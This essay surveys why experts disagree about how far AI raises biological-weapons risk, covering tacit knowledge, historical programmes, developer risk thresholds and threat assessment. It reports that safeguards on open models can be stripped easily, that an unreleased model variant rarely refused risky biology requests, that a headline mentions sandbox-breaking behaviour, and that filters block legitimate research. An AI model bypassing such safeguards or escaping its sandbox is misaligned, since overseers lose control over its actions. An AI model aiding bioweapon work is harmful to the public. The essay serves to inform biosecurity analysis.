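# Expert judgement on AI and biological risk: why specialists disagree, and how their views can be elicited and shared

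## What is in dispute, and whose judgement is sought?

Biological risk, or biorisk, is the chance that human activity causes an epidemic or other large-scale biological harm. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026), a review of the field, divides prevention into two branches. Biosecurity aims to stop people from making, acquiring or releasing harmful agents deliberately or without authority, while biosafety deals with accidents in legitimate research. Since about 2023, specialists have debated how much artificial intelligence changes the risk in both branches, and they have not reached agreement.

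Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, has warned that powerful AI makes intelligence available to malicious but otherwise average people, and that if such people get an easy way to kill millions, one of them will eventually use it. Steph Batalis, a biosecurity researcher at Georgetown University, points out that having the skill to make a biological weapon does not make a person want one. *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?*, an early 2026 article in Transformer, quotes them both and reports that the United States alone produces nearly 10,000 PhDs in the biological and biomedical sciences every year, yet the deadliest biological attack in its modern history, the anthrax letters of 2001, killed five people.

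Amodei and Batalis can both be right, because Amodei is talking about what happens once the means are easy to get, while Batalis is talking about how rarely people with the means have wanted to use them. Much of the disagreement is similarly between compatible claims about different questions, so the terms need to be defined first.

### Uplift, and two kinds of AI model

Uplift is how much better a person can do a task with an AI system than without it, so it depends on what people can already do without AI. CSET, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology where Batalis works, stresses that people, including non-experts, can already find the foundational information and resources for causing biological harm without AI. A model that repeats what a search engine would have found gives little uplift, even if it sounds expert. Jasper Götting of SecureBio, a non-profit that tests AI models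 for biological risk, thinks such a model can help more than that. He told Transformer that receiving the information already assembled is very different from searching for the pieces and probably failing.

Large language models (LLMs), such as ChatGPT and Claude, are AI systems trained mainly on text. They answer questions and carry out tasks in ordinary language. Biological design tools are AI models trained on biological data, such as protein or genome sequences, to predict or design biological molecules. The best known, Google DeepMind's AlphaFold, has predicted the structures of more than 200 million proteins; before 2020, determining a single structure took months or years. Design tools can propose something new, while LLMs mostly combine existing knowledge, but LLMs are much easier for non-specialists to use. A reporter for Transformer who has a doctorate in neuroscience looked up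 a half-remembered protein in AlphaFold's database and could make little of the results.

This contrast used to give a rough guide to who benefits from which tools, with LLMs helping novices and design tools helping people who were already experts, but it is becoming less reliable. OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities*, published in November 2026, reports that the company's general-purpose models designed new proteins using only reasoning and ordinary code, and that laboratory tests showed evidence of binding across five targets. These are the company's own results, and specialised models still helped to supply sequences and pick candidates for testing. The two kinds of tool still differ in how easily they can be controlled. Companies can filter or withdraw an LLM that runs on their own servers, but nobody can recall a tool that is fully open-source. An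 analysis that Chan and colleagues cite found that 61.5% of the biological tools it classed as potentially dangerous were fully open-source.

A wet lab is a laboratory where people handle living cells, organisms or liquid reagents rather than work on a computer. CSET describes AI-enabled designs as digital predictions that cause no physical harm until somebody produces them. Lalitha Sundaram, who works on biosecurity at the University of Cambridge, calls this step from digital design to physical production a significant pinch point. She cites a March 2025 report in which the US National Academies judged that AI tools could already help to design molecules such as toxins but could not modify or create pathogens, and that better tools do not necessarily ease the physical bottlenecks. That report predates every LLM release discussed below. Laboratory scientists themselves dispute how much laboratory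 skill is tacit knowledge, learned by doing and hard to write down, and how much of it a model can supply.

### Why capability is not the same as risk

Capability is what a model can do, usually as measured in a test, while risk is the harm that may come to people. Chan and colleagues explain that the risk from a capability also depends on the user's expertise and intent, access to laboratory tools and materials, and the safeguards in place.

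Two people can agree exactly about uplift and still differ tenfold about risk, because they disagree about how many groups will attempt an attack. Suppose, using invented numbers, that ten groups try in a decade and each has a one-in-a-thousand chance of success. The expected number of successful attacks is 10 × 0.001, or 0.01, and an AI system that doubles each group's chance raises it to 0.02. If only one group tries, the same doubling raises it from 0.001 to 0.002. They can also disagree about how many deaths a successful attack would cause. The number of attempts may itself change, as Sundaram raises the possibility that AI could influence what people believe about the usefulness of biological weapons and so erode the norm against them.

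The size of the uplift also depends on who receives it. According to Chan and colleagues, lone actors mainly gain information and help with troubleshooting, but their lack of skill still limits them. Organised groups can pool people and equipment to act on the same information. Insiders at a laboratory already have access, so safeguards on the model are less relevant. States gain little relative to their already high capability, though a small improvement to a large programme may matter more in absolute terms.

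Models with the same underlying capability can pose different risks if their safeguards differ, and the effect of safeguards is easy to measure. On 30 October 2026 OpenAI released GPT-Rosalind-6, a biology model for approved organisations only. Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó una IA para biología que responde más consultas de riesgo* (2026) reports that it has the same weights, the numerical parameters that fix how a model works, as OpenAI's main model, GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI changed how much the model will answer and who may use it. On a test of biorisk knowledge, GPT-Rosalind-6 refused 9.4% of the questions and GPT-6 Astra 29.2%. With refusals counted as failures, GPT-Rosalind-6 scored 78.3% and GPT-6 Astra 63.3%. Because the two models share weights, these scores do not show a difference in underlying capability.

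### Who the experts are

Nobody observes the whole path from a model's answer to an outbreak. Each of the professions below sees a stretch of it.

Virologists and bench biologists know what written instructions leave out because they regularly deal with cultures that will not grow, contaminated samples and protocols that work in one laboratory and fail in the next. But they rarely meet anyone who means harm, and they may not see what the strongest models can do without filters. Anthropic loosened the biology filters on its public model Claude Fable 5 in August 2026, cutting blocked requests by about 85%, but it continued to block virology and toxicology (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*). A virologist may therefore have been unimpressed by the public version because its filters blocked their requests.

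Biosecurity policy specialists work on rules: treaties, the oversight of risky research, and the checks that sellers of synthetic DNA run on their customers. Every day they see gaps between what should happen and what does. In early 2026, for instance, no US rule required DNA sellers to screen orders. Understandably, these specialists often rank AI below such gaps. David Manheim, founder of the Association for Long Term Existence and Resilience, told Transformer that the vast majority of what would reduce biorisk has nothing to do with AI. Most policy specialists no longer run experiments, if they ever did, and few see classified intelligence or a company's unpublished test results.

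National security and non-proliferation analysts study which states and groups have sought biological weapons, why they wanted them, and why most of them failed. A standard case is Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that attacked the Tokyo subway in 1995. It made a nerve agent, a chemical weapon, but released it so ineptly that 14 people died when hundreds might have. Many analysts conclude that organisation matters as much as science. Hailey Wingo, of the Verification Research, Training and Information Centre, thinks AI help with planning an attack could be a bigger near-term risk than AI help with designing a weapon. Much of what these analysts know is secret, and they seldom watch ordinary laboratory work or tests of AI models.

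AI developers and the outside evaluators they bring in see the models, including versions that are never released to the public. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) covers several variants of one OpenAI model, including one with its biological safeguards removed. SecureBio found mixed changes from earlier models and no distinct step up in biological capability. It also found that an early variant, tested with the outer filters off, rarely refused a type of request that earlier models had refused. OpenAI then supplied a corrected variant. Evaluators seldom see physical results, and they see attackers even less often. Turner's *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) describes several tests, one of which is a laboratory workflow carried out entirely in simulation, on harmless stand-in organisms. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 in early 2026, it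 acknowledged that it had a limited understanding of the threat actors and of how a model's capabilities translate into real-world risk, partly because of restrictions on information.

Unlike the other groups, generalist forecasters do not specialise in biology. They assign probabilities to events such as elections, wars, price changes and epidemics, and their forecasts are scored once the outcomes are known. A superforecaster is a generalist whose forecasts in past tournaments were unusually accurate. Forecasters usually start from the base rate, which is how often an event has happened among comparable cases, and then adjust it. Few could tell a sound laboratory protocol from a bad one. Their records also come mostly from questions that resolved within months or a few years, which differ from questions about a catastrophe that may never happen.

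Many people belong to two of these groups. SecureBio, for example, is both a biosecurity organisation and a model evaluator. Working biologists also supply much of the material for developers' tests. For one OpenAI evaluation that Turner describes, seven academics contributed 21 experimental results that they had not yet made public. A person's group indicates fairly well what evidence they have handled, but much less well what they conclude from it.

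### Why judgement has to stand in for measurement

Cyber-attacks are so common that analysts can compare successful ones with failed ones. Batalis puts the number of biological attacks in history at fewer than a couple of dozen. With so few cases, she points out, it is hard to know whether a lack of knowledge or something else holds people back.

Waiting for an AI-assisted attack does not help much either. If an event has not occurred in *n* years, a statistical rule of thumb excludes, with 95% confidence, only rates above roughly 3/*n* a year. Public chatbots were a little over three years old when Transformer reported that no AI-enabled biological attack had taken place, so the record excludes only rates above about one a year, which hardly anyone had proposed. The rule also assumes a constant rate, but the models keep changing.

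Experiments can do better, but only on parts of the problem, because testing the whole of it would be unethical. Chan and colleagues cite a 2026 study in which novices with LLMs were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet on eight sets of biosecurity-relevant tasks done on a computer. They also cite a randomised controlled trial, which assigns participants to groups by chance to measure the effect of one factor. In that trial, 153 novices worked in a real laboratory, and access to LLMs from mid-2025 did not significantly improve their ability to complete the tasks. The two results are compatible because they concern different activities, and Chan and colleagues warn against comparing such estimates directly. Neither study measured how a determined group would fare at obtaining materials unnoticed or carrying out an attack.

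Release schedules also limit what evidence can be gathered. SecureBio received access to GPT-6.2 Astra on 26 October 2026, delivered preliminary findings four days later and its final report on 13 November, and OpenAI released the model on 17 November. Three weeks is too short for a laboratory trial with human participants, so somebody has to decide using the evidence available by then.

### What the developers have decided so far

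Anthropic and OpenAI publish system cards with their major releases, which set out a model's test results and safeguards, and both companies sort biological danger into levels. Anthropic's CB-1 covers capabilities relating to the synthesis of non-novel chemical or biological weapons, and CB-2 covers novel ones. In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, dated 22 September, Anthropic treats the model as having CB-1 but not CB-2 capabilities, because it shares with the earlier Claude Mythos 5.1 several weaknesses that limit its ability to substitute for scarce human expertise.

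In its June *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic also judged that the model had not crossed CB-2, but described this judgement as much less clear than for earlier models. It held the same view, with some uncertainty, in its *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1 on 1 September. Between the two, Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) included an updated version of this threshold, which covers novel weapons. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, reads the new wording as depending only on whether a model can substitute for scarce human expertise, and worries that it leaves out other routes to the same harm.

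Anthropic released a newer model, Claude Mythos 5.2, on 9 November and again decided against CB-2. *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, by thezvi, quotes test results from the model's system card. Participants used the model on two demanding scientific scenarios, and 27 of the 32 said they could not have finished within the 16 hours allowed without it. Graders estimated that reproducing the work unaided would have taken 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Opus 5.5. Yet no report has scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and Anthropic describes "subtle yet pervasive failures of judgment" in the model. This leaves room for interpretation, because the results will alarm readers who care most about time saved but not those who care about whether the plans would work. Thezvi agrees with Anthropic's decision but asks what score would have led to the opposite one.

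OpenAI's risk scale has a High level and, above it, a Critical level. OpenAI rated GPT-Rosalind-6 as High for biology and chemistry after the model passed the indicative mark on three of four evaluations. Infobae reports that OpenAI also cautioned that such tests measure specific capabilities and do not fully examine the ability to cause biological harm. OpenAI gave GPT-6.2 the same rating in November, according to a system card passage quoted in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. Thezvi doubts that GPT-6.2 deserves a Critical rating for biology, but is not sure.

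These ratings determine who can use which version of a model. Anthropic sells one underlying model in two versions, and Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that the public version, Fable 5.2, blocks most biology research tasks and passes them to an older model, Opus 5. Organisations that want the less restricted Mythos must apply through a vetting programme. If the cautious judgement is wrong, the filters block legitimate research. Underestimating the risk would be much harder to undo. In September 2026, Anthropic said it had blocked scientists who were using its models in ways that could support the development of biological weapons, according to CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons*.

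## How do virologists and laboratory scientists form their views?

Anthropic's decisions about its CB-2 level depend largely on whether a model can substitute for scarce human expertise. Virologists and other laboratory scientists, who have some of that expertise, tend to judge claims about AI against their own laboratory work, where much of what they try fails. *Guess I was wrong about AIxBio risks*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes this kind of reasoning. The writer once worked on a project to join two parts of a gene, and not a very harmful one, but it never worked, even in what should have been a competent laboratory. An untrained person with a chatbot would have to do something far harder, so the writer concluded that AI-assisted biological attacks were "basically a non-threat". As the title shows, the writer has since changed their mind.

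Experience can also make difficult work look easy. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who studies weapons programmes at George Mason University, interviewed scientists who had worked on American and Soviet biological weapons. In the Hear This Idea podcast episode *Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley on Barriers to Bioweapons*, she recalls asking a Russian former weapons scientist, soon after the anthrax letters of 2001, whether terrorists could make an anthrax weapon. He said that of course they could. She then asked him to describe each stage of the work, and at every stage he thought of something else the group would have to know, obtain or hire somebody for. By the end he supposed it was not so simple. Former American weapons scientists changed their answers in the same way.

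The Russian learned nothing new between his two answers. His answer probably changed because practised people stop noticing what they do, so they leave it out until somebody makes them go through it. His second answer may be more accurate, but it is also biased, because anyone who lists obstacles one at a time will find many, and the exercise doesn't account for how often a determined group could try again.

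### The tacit-knowledge argument

The chemist turned philosopher Michael Polanyi argued in 1966 that scientists rely on know-how passed down through tradition and practice as well as on explicit methods. *Tacit Knowledge and Biosecurity* (2026), a University of Virginia account of the debate, traces the idea to Polanyi and to the economist Friedrich Hayek, who made a similar point about buyers and sellers in 1945.

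The sociologist Harry Collins later studied how such know-how moves between laboratories. In his best-known case, which Ben Ouagrham-Gormley retells, Soviet physicists reported measurements of the quality of sapphire crystals that nobody in the West could match, and Western scientists suspected them of making the numbers up. The method involved hanging the crystal from a greased thread. One British laboratory had used animal grease. After the Soviet Union collapsed, a Russian visitor showed the laboratory that his group used human skin oil, which they applied by running the thread behind an ear or under the nose. Even after watching him, the British group needed about a year to get the same results.

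Ben Ouagrham-Gormley and her colleague Kathleen Vogel applied the idea to biological weapons. Their argument has several steps, and critics attack different ones.

One argument starts from the claim that written protocols are incomplete. Vogel studied a New York laboratory that had synthesised poliovirus in the early 2000s, which many people feared would give terrorists a blueprint. Much of the experiment's success depended on one low-tech preparatory step. Students learn the technique in ordinary courses, but some members of the laboratory did it much better than others. A postdoctoral researcher came from Belgium to learn it and succeeded after about a year, but he could not repeat it at home, possibly because the water was different.

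Living material makes such problems worse, because microbes respond to humidity, water and handling in ways that nobody can fully measure. Skill with one microbe also helps little with another, so a group that fails and switches to a different agent has to begin again.

Weapons work requires skills that biologists do not ordinarily learn. In the 1970s the Soviet Union staffed Vector, one of its main biological weapons centres, with leading virologists from Novosibirsk. They spent about five years learning the work, even with teachers from an older weapons institute. Veterans of the American programme, which had no such teachers, told Ben Ouagrham-Gormley that they needed about two decades to feel they knew their agents well enough.

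Even within one programme, documents were not enough to reproduce a weapon. A Soviet institute that had developed an anthrax weapon sent another institute a sample and 400 pages of documentation. The recipients failed for two years to produce the weapon, then asked the developers to come in person. Production took three more years, and the resulting weapon differed from the original.

Finally, a secret programme has to keep its people apart and choose them for loyalty, which stops knowledge from reaching those who need it. South Africa's programme put a dentist in charge of one of its facilities. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley thinks only the United States and the Soviet Union succeeded in developing biological weapons, and that even their success was limited. Her 2014 book, *Barriers to Bioweapons*, gives an estimate of $35 billion for the cost of the Soviet programme.

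If every step of the argument holds, an LLM mostly supplies the kind of knowledge that was already easiest to get. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley adds that a tool helps only people who can tell when it has gone wrong. She cites a former student who found that even the PCR machine, the standard device for copying DNA, automates only one step of the job. Her examples of AI going wrong are less persuasive today because they come from the early days of ChatGPT. In one, a nuclear weapons expert asked the chatbot about himself, and it described testimony to Congress that he had never given. Her findings about apprenticeship and secrecy do not depend on how good the chatbot is.

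### What Aum Shinrikyo shows

Writers on this subject most often cite the case of Aum Shinrikyo, the cult that released a nerve agent in Tokyo and also tried biological weapons. *Tacit Knowledge*, the second of three essays Abi Olvera wrote in 2026 for the Golden Gate Institute for AI, describes how the cult, which had an estimated $1 billion, sprayed what it believed was anthrax from a rooftop. It harmed nobody, because the strain was not virulent and almost everything about the preparation was also wrong. Olvera attributes the errors to a lack of experience with those particular steps.

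Accounts differ on who made the errors. Olvera describes a team of specialists that included doctors, engineers and microbiologists. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley says that the people on the biological side had no expertise in biology, except perhaps the head of the programme, whose knowledge did not apply to the agents he had chosen. If Olvera is right, trained people with plenty of money failed, which means the barrier is high. Failure by amateurs, as Ben Ouagrham-Gormley describes, would be weaker evidence that a patient graduate student with a good AI system would also fail.

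A commenter on Olvera's essay who had worked with DNA dismissed the case as "freakish incompetence" that might not happen again. The commenter preferred the example of the Rajneeshee cult, which used *Salmonella* in 1984 to try to sway a local election in Oregon. That attack was more methodical and made hundreds of people ill, though nobody died.

Aum got much further with chemistry than with biology, even though it had the same money and the same need for secrecy in both. This fits the claim that living material is harder to work with, but the cult may also have had better chemists than biologists.

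### What practitioners told Olvera

Olvera based her series on conversations with biosecurity professionals who had decades of hands-on laboratory experience. The opening essay, *To Forecast AI's Impact on Biosecurity, We Asked*, uses estimates from Matt Sharkey of the American research institute RAND and the microbiologist Michael Montague. She does not say there how many people she interviewed or how she chose them, so her essays are better read as a well-informed argument than as a survey of the profession.

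Olvera lists nine factors that, according to practitioners, keep biological weapons rare. Broadly, she explains that such weapons are hard to make and work poorly as weapons. An attacker cannot time or aim a virus, and vaccinating their own side would reveal the plan. For nearly any practical goal, a bomb, a gun or a cyber-attack is cheaper and more predictable. Olvera argues that AI also makes these other attacks easier to plan, so it does not yet give anyone much reason to switch to biology. She acknowledges that this could change if new kinds of attackers appear or if automated laboratories reduce the skill required.

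David Manheim gave Transformer a simpler explanation, that terrorism of any kind is rare because most people do not want to commit it. The article adds that those who do rarely have the biological expertise and resources for a lethal biological weapon, though how rarely is hard to quantify. *How to Defend Against AI-Designed Viruses* (Kaelber, 2026) mentions five cases that Anthropic disclosed in September, in which users hid their countries while asking Claude for help with enhancing pathogens or toxins. This suggests that some people interested in the subject would rather not be identified, though it does not prove that they planned to attack anyone.

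The last essay, *AI Can Help Plan a Bioweapon. Building One is Still Hard*, deals with production. Biological materials spoil, equipment drifts out of adjustment, and a clandestine laboratory cannot call a repair technician. Every stage has to succeed. Olvera illustrates this with seven steps that each have a 50% chance of working, so the chance that all seven work is less than 1%. She concludes that the odds remain extremely low even if an LLM helps with some of the steps.

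The arithmetic is right, but it supports a weaker conclusion than it seems to. Suppose AI raises three of the seven steps from 50% to 90%. The chance of completing all seven goes from 0.8% to 4.6%, which is still low but nearly six times as high. The calculation also allows only one attempt at each step. With two independent attempts at 50% each, a step succeeds 75% of the time and the whole chain about 13% of the time. Real attempts are not independent, and some failures stay hidden until much later, as Olvera points out. How fast a person can notice and correct a mistake therefore matters at least as much as the number of steps, and an AI system might plausibly help with this.

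Montague doubts that AI could help much with designing a new virus. He told Olvera that this is harder than rocketry because engineers can usually tell which part of a failed rocket went wrong, but a virus designer may not be able to tell whether a failed design was close to working or biologically impossible. On this view, AI cannot answer that question either, because nobody has done the experiments that would provide the data.

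Olvera also claims that the people who understand these risks best do not write about them in public. She says most of them work in laboratories, government agencies or national security, which leaves advocacy and policy organisations to write about worst cases. It is plausible that these specialists have less time to write essays, but she offers no count, and there are exceptions. Steph Guerra, who leads RAND's research on AI and biotechnology, began as a molecular biologist working on cancer prevention. In RAND's *Biosecurity in the Age of AI* (2026), she agrees that getting information from a model is one small step on a long pathway. But she also reports that her team could remove the safeguards from capable, freely downloadable models cheaply and easily. She wants defences along the whole pathway.

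### Can a model teach hand skill?

Roger Brent and Greg McKelvey, also writing for RAND, argue most directly against the tacit-knowledge argument in a 2025 paper, *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*. They want analysts to stop presuming that making a biological weapon requires tacit knowledge. According to *Tacit Knowledge and Biosecurity*, they define such knowledge as whatever people working on a technical project cannot easily put into words. They then divide it into separate capabilities and argue that a model may be able to put guidance on each of them into words. From their own sessions with models available in late 2024, they judged that those models could already give meaningful help. They also argue that many developers understate the risk in their safety assessments because these developers take the tacit-knowledge barrier for granted.

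Brent and McKelvey's main example is Anders Breivik, the Norwegian far-right terrorist who killed 77 people in 2011. He had no real scientific training, but he used the internet to learn difficult chemical work and built a bomb that exploded. His notes show him choosing between alternatives and solving problems that his instructions had not covered, tasks that are supposed to require tacit knowledge. Brent and McKelvey assert that his work was more complex than the laboratory manipulations people use with animal viruses.

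Breivik's case is good evidence of what a motivated novice can teach himself, but weaker evidence about biology, because he worked with chemicals, which don't die, mutate or get overgrown by stray bacteria as living cultures can. Brent and McKelvey also chose his case because he succeeded, much as sceptics choose Aum because it failed.

The reader who objected to Olvera's account of Aum also objected to her account of bench work. Olvera describes scientists who sense the right pressure on a pipette and can tell from a slight cloudiness whether a solution is right. The reader called this "a slight exaggeration". In the reader's experience, basic coordination is enough for most solutions, and introductory chemistry courses teach students to spot measurement errors, a skill Olvera treats as a matter of craft. Like Olvera, the reader did not expect biological weapons to become a huge problem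 very soon, but thought tacit knowledge was a poor explanation for this. This is one anonymous comment, but it comes from the kind of person whose judgement Olvera asks readers to trust.

Results from the laboratory trial with 153 novices can support either side. Olvera cites it because access to LLMs brought no meaningful improvement across the whole workflow. Active Site, which ran the trial, agrees about the main result in *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, but also reports signs that the models helped modestly with tasks involving tacit knowledge. Researchers at SecureBio and RAND then reviewed the participants' conversations with the models and found that the models often gave wrong advice, according to a digest in Homeland Security Newswire's *A Startup Wants to Fight AI Bioweapons with AI*. Poor manual skill was therefore not the only reason that novices failed.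 This weakens the trial as support for the tacit-knowledge argument, because developers can correct bad advice in a later model and the trial does not show how the same novices would have done with good advice.

Machines may also take over the manual work. The podcast's host asked Ben Ouagrham-Gormley about an automated helper that could look at a dish and tell a beginner whether the cells were healthy. She considers recognising a "happy" cell a typical piece of tacit knowledge, and did not think a machine could do it. Olvera, writing later, says that AI systems can already give live video feedback on how someone handles laboratory equipment. Even her most sceptical interviewees expected that general-purpose laboratory robots, guided by AI that had learned from thousands of experiments, could eventually make expertise much easier to pass on.

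They did not think this had happened yet. Today's automated laboratories serve particular projects, and experts have to recalibrate them for each new workflow. Olvera adds that no legitimate automated laboratory would carry out the most dangerous stages, though she notes that this assumes proper regulation, which does not yet exist. Manheim sounds less sure in Axios' *A convergence of biological risks* (2026). He says that AI cannot get around the need for physical checking, and he hopes that laboratories will refuse to let AI systems do things that nobody understands. So the sceptics' case is partly a forecast of how quickly laboratories will automate and how strictly their owners will control them, and years of laboratory work are limited preparation for making that forecast.

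### Claus Wilke's argument from trade-offs

Claus Wilke is a computational biologist who has designed viruses on a computer and now develops and evaluates AI for designing proteins. He gives a reason for doubt that is unrelated to hands-on laboratory skill. In September 2026 he answered a warning about AI-made superviruses from the economics writer Noah Smith. Doug Belshaw quotes him at length in *AI-engineered superviruses probably aren't going to kill us all any time soon*.

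Wilke argues that a virus generally cannot be both extremely lethal and extremely contagious. Seasonal flu infects the upper airways, so it passes easily between people. H5N1 bird flu attaches deep in the lungs, which makes the illness worse but limits its spread. Wilke sees no reason to think AI could work around such trade-offs without long and expensive basic research that nobody has done. He accepts that an AI-designed agent might one day kill hundreds or even a couple of thousand people, but he is "quite confident" that an attack killing millions is not a worry for at least a few decades.

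He adds that a pandemic virus would kill the most people if it were only moderately lethal, because people who feel well enough to go out spread the infection. He thinks COVID-19 came close to this worst case, and he doubts that a designed virus could do more damage.

Richard Moulange, who works on AI and biosecurity policy at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, rejects the idea that nature sets the limit. He told 80,000 Hours that engineers already make materials far stronger than any in nature, and that AI could help even a state such as Russia to build something worse than the world has seen. His analogy shows that engineers can sometimes exceed what nature has produced, but not that anyone can do so in this case. A better reason to be cautious about Wilke's trade-off is that natural selection favours the viruses that spread, not the most harmful ones, so the lack of a natural example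 is only moderate evidence that none is possible. The trade-off also has exceptions, such as smallpox, which killed about three in ten of the people it infected and still spread for centuries.

Experiments so far partly support both men. According to Scientific American's *Scientists are using AI to design new viruses. Should they be?*, researchers have used AI to create working viruses that are new to science. Wilke calls it "virtually impossible" to design a virus with AI, and if he means any virus at all, this result contradicts him. But the new viruses infect only bacteria and are more than 90% similar to known ones. Axios describes them as many steps away from a virus that targets humans.

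Even if Wilke is right, his argument concerns only new designs, so it does not address whether an LLM could help somebody produce or release an existing pathogen. His upper limit is also very high, since COVID-19 killed millions of people. He finds that limit reassuring because civilisation survived, but a health minister might not be reassured. The bioengineer Drew Endy reasons from the consequences. In his strategy paper *Biosecurity Really* (Hoover Institution, 2025), he points out that the effects of a self-reproducing weapon, unlike those of a nuclear one, might not stay near the point of release.

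### What bench experience qualifies someone to judge

A working virologist can say how often trained people fail at a given task, what a protocol leaves out, and whether anyone has shown that a design works in a living organism. Few others in the debate can, which is a good reason to consult virologists about any claim that an AI model "can make" something.

Virologists' and laboratory scientists' experience is a weaker guide to what motivated novices can do. The beginners they supervise have mentors, deadlines and other commitments, and are judged by the standards of publishable research. Few supervisors have watched someone spend years alone on a single goal with an AI assistant available at any hour. Breivik's case suggests that such a person can get further than a teacher would expect, but the apprenticeship cases suggest that they could also be stuck for a year without finding out why.

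The tacit-knowledge argument also limits the authority of the scientists who make it. If skill does not carry over from one microbe to another, or from civilian work to weapons, then most virologists have no direct experience of the later stages of weapons work. Almost nobody else has recent experience of them, since the United States ended its weapons programme in 1969 and the Soviet programme ended in the early 1990s. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley says that this leaves nobody with the authority to settle what is feasible. Practitioners also disagree with each other. Two of those Olvera consulted gave estimates of how many Americans could misuse viral genomes that differed more than a hundredfold.

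Laboratory work gives scientists no special insight into whether a terrorist would prefer a bomb to a biological weapon, which depends on motives, or into how fast AI will improve. Scientists often judge the pace of AI by their memory of earlier scares. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley and her host each chose a past technology that suited their argument. She recalled similar alarm about the gene-editing tool CRISPR, and ten years later researchers were still learning how it worked. Her host cited solar power, whose price kept falling although official forecasters repeatedly expected it to stop.

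Ben Ouagrham-Gormley complains that people go "from zero to 100" whenever a new technology appears. She would like them to ask how much it helps a particular user, whether not at all, by half a percent or by 10%. She agreed with her host that even 10% would be a lot.

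## How do biosecurity, national security and AI safety specialists form theirs?

Laboratory scientists tend to start by asking whether an experiment would work, while security specialists start with somebody who wants to do harm and ask what stands in their way. The security specialists' approach is called threat assessment, and it usually covers capability, intent and opportunity, all of which an attack requires. Capability is what a person or group can do, including what they could learn or pay others to do. Intent is what they want. Opportunity is whether they can get the materials, premises and time they need without anyone stopping them.

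Richard Moulange, the policy specialist who thinks engineers could build something worse than nature has produced, accepts that intent is rare. He told 80,000 Hours that people too easily assume there are "omnicidal people on every street corner", but he points out that both Aum Shinrikyo and al-Qaeda tried to develop biological weapons. Many bench scientists see Aum's failed anthrax attack as evidence of how hard the work is. Moulange stresses that the cult tried at all, and thinks an AI system could help a group today avoid some of the same mistakes. The blogger oliviahelens, in *The Lucretius Problem of Biosecurity*, also takes the case as evidence that the motive exists and that the open question is competence. Because a new tool can change competence quickly, even if motives change slowly, a long record of failures reassures these specialists less than it reassures many biologists.

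### The typical attacker and the most capable one

Suppose, using invented numbers, that 100 groups try to cause an epidemic. Ninety-nine of them each have a one-in-a-million chance of succeeding. The last has trained staff and a good laboratory, and its chance is one in 100. The average chance is about one in 10,000, so it is right to expect a typical attempt to fail. But the capable group accounts for about 99% of the total risk. An AI system that doubled that group's chance would nearly double the total, while one that doubled the chances of the other 99 would raise it by only about 1%.

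Threat analysts therefore focus most on the worst plausible attacker. This approach is weak because there is no agreed limit to what counts as plausible. An analyst can always imagine a more capable group, and a count of past attacks will not prove them wrong. The example also assumes that the capable group exists, but an analyst would need to find out whether it does.

Analysts also try to separate how likely something is from how confident they are in saying so. A virologist who has watched a technique fail for 20 years and an analyst with two old reports about a secret programme might both call an attack unlikely, but the analyst should be much quicker to change their mind. In its threat intelligence report *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026), for example, Anthropic attributes some campaigns to copy its models to particular Chinese companies "with high confidence",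 but does not claim to know the intentions of biologists who used Claude in worrying ways.

### Why a comparison with bombs may miss the point

Olvera's interviewees thought that other weapons would serve nearly any practical goal better than biological ones. But someone who wants to kill as many people as possible, whoever they are, has few alternatives to a pandemic. A contagious disease keeps spreading after its release, and oliviahelens notes that no other weapon does this. Such a person would not be deterred by being unable to aim the weapon or protect their own side.

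This is the scope argument, and it implies that an analyst should count the few terrorists who want mass death and leave out the majority, who want territory, concessions or revenge on a particular enemy. Those few matter out of proportion to their number, since one attack that kills a million people does as much harm as 10,000 attacks that kill 100 each. However, the argument doesn't show whether they could succeed. They may find it especially hard to recruit skilled colleagues, who would have to accept that their own families might die.

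### The case for worrying about states

States have fewer problems with staff and equipment. Abhishaike Mahajan, whose essay on the future of biosecurity oliviahelens was answering, is not afraid of states. He thinks most have too much to lose by violating the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans such weapons, and he expects that a state willing to do something so extreme would choose chemical or nuclear weapons instead.

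In reply, oliviahelens points out that the Soviet Union began planning a huge expansion of its weapons programme in 1971, during negotiations on the treaty, which it signed the following year. The treaty has no real means of verification or enforcement. She also cites a 2025 State Department report, which concluded that Russia and North Korea maintain offensive programmes. The report raised concerns about Iran and China, and warned for the first time that China could use publicly available AI tools to advance work related to biological weapons.

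The Soviet case is good evidence that a government may sign the treaty and ignore it. The recent accusations are harder to assess because they come from one government that keeps most of its evidence secret. In 2001 the United States accused five states of running covert programmes, including Iraq, where inspectors found no stockpiles after the 2003 invasion. Moulange mentions Senate testimony by Jeff Alstott, formerly of RAND, that classified records contain evidence of a desire to use biological weapons strategically, but outsiders can't check those records either.

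A state may also possess biological weapons without using them. According to Moulange, the Soviet Union very likely produced viable weapons in large quantities, including contagious ones, and its leaders meant them for a large-scale war with the United States, which never came. For oliviahelens, a state might use such weapons short of open war because it could plausibly deny responsibility. She also considers them uniquely destructive because they spread, but this partly undercuts her first point, since a weapon that may spread back to the state that used it is a poor choice for a limited, deniable operation. There is much stronger public evidence that some states want biological weapons than that AI has brought any of them closer to one.

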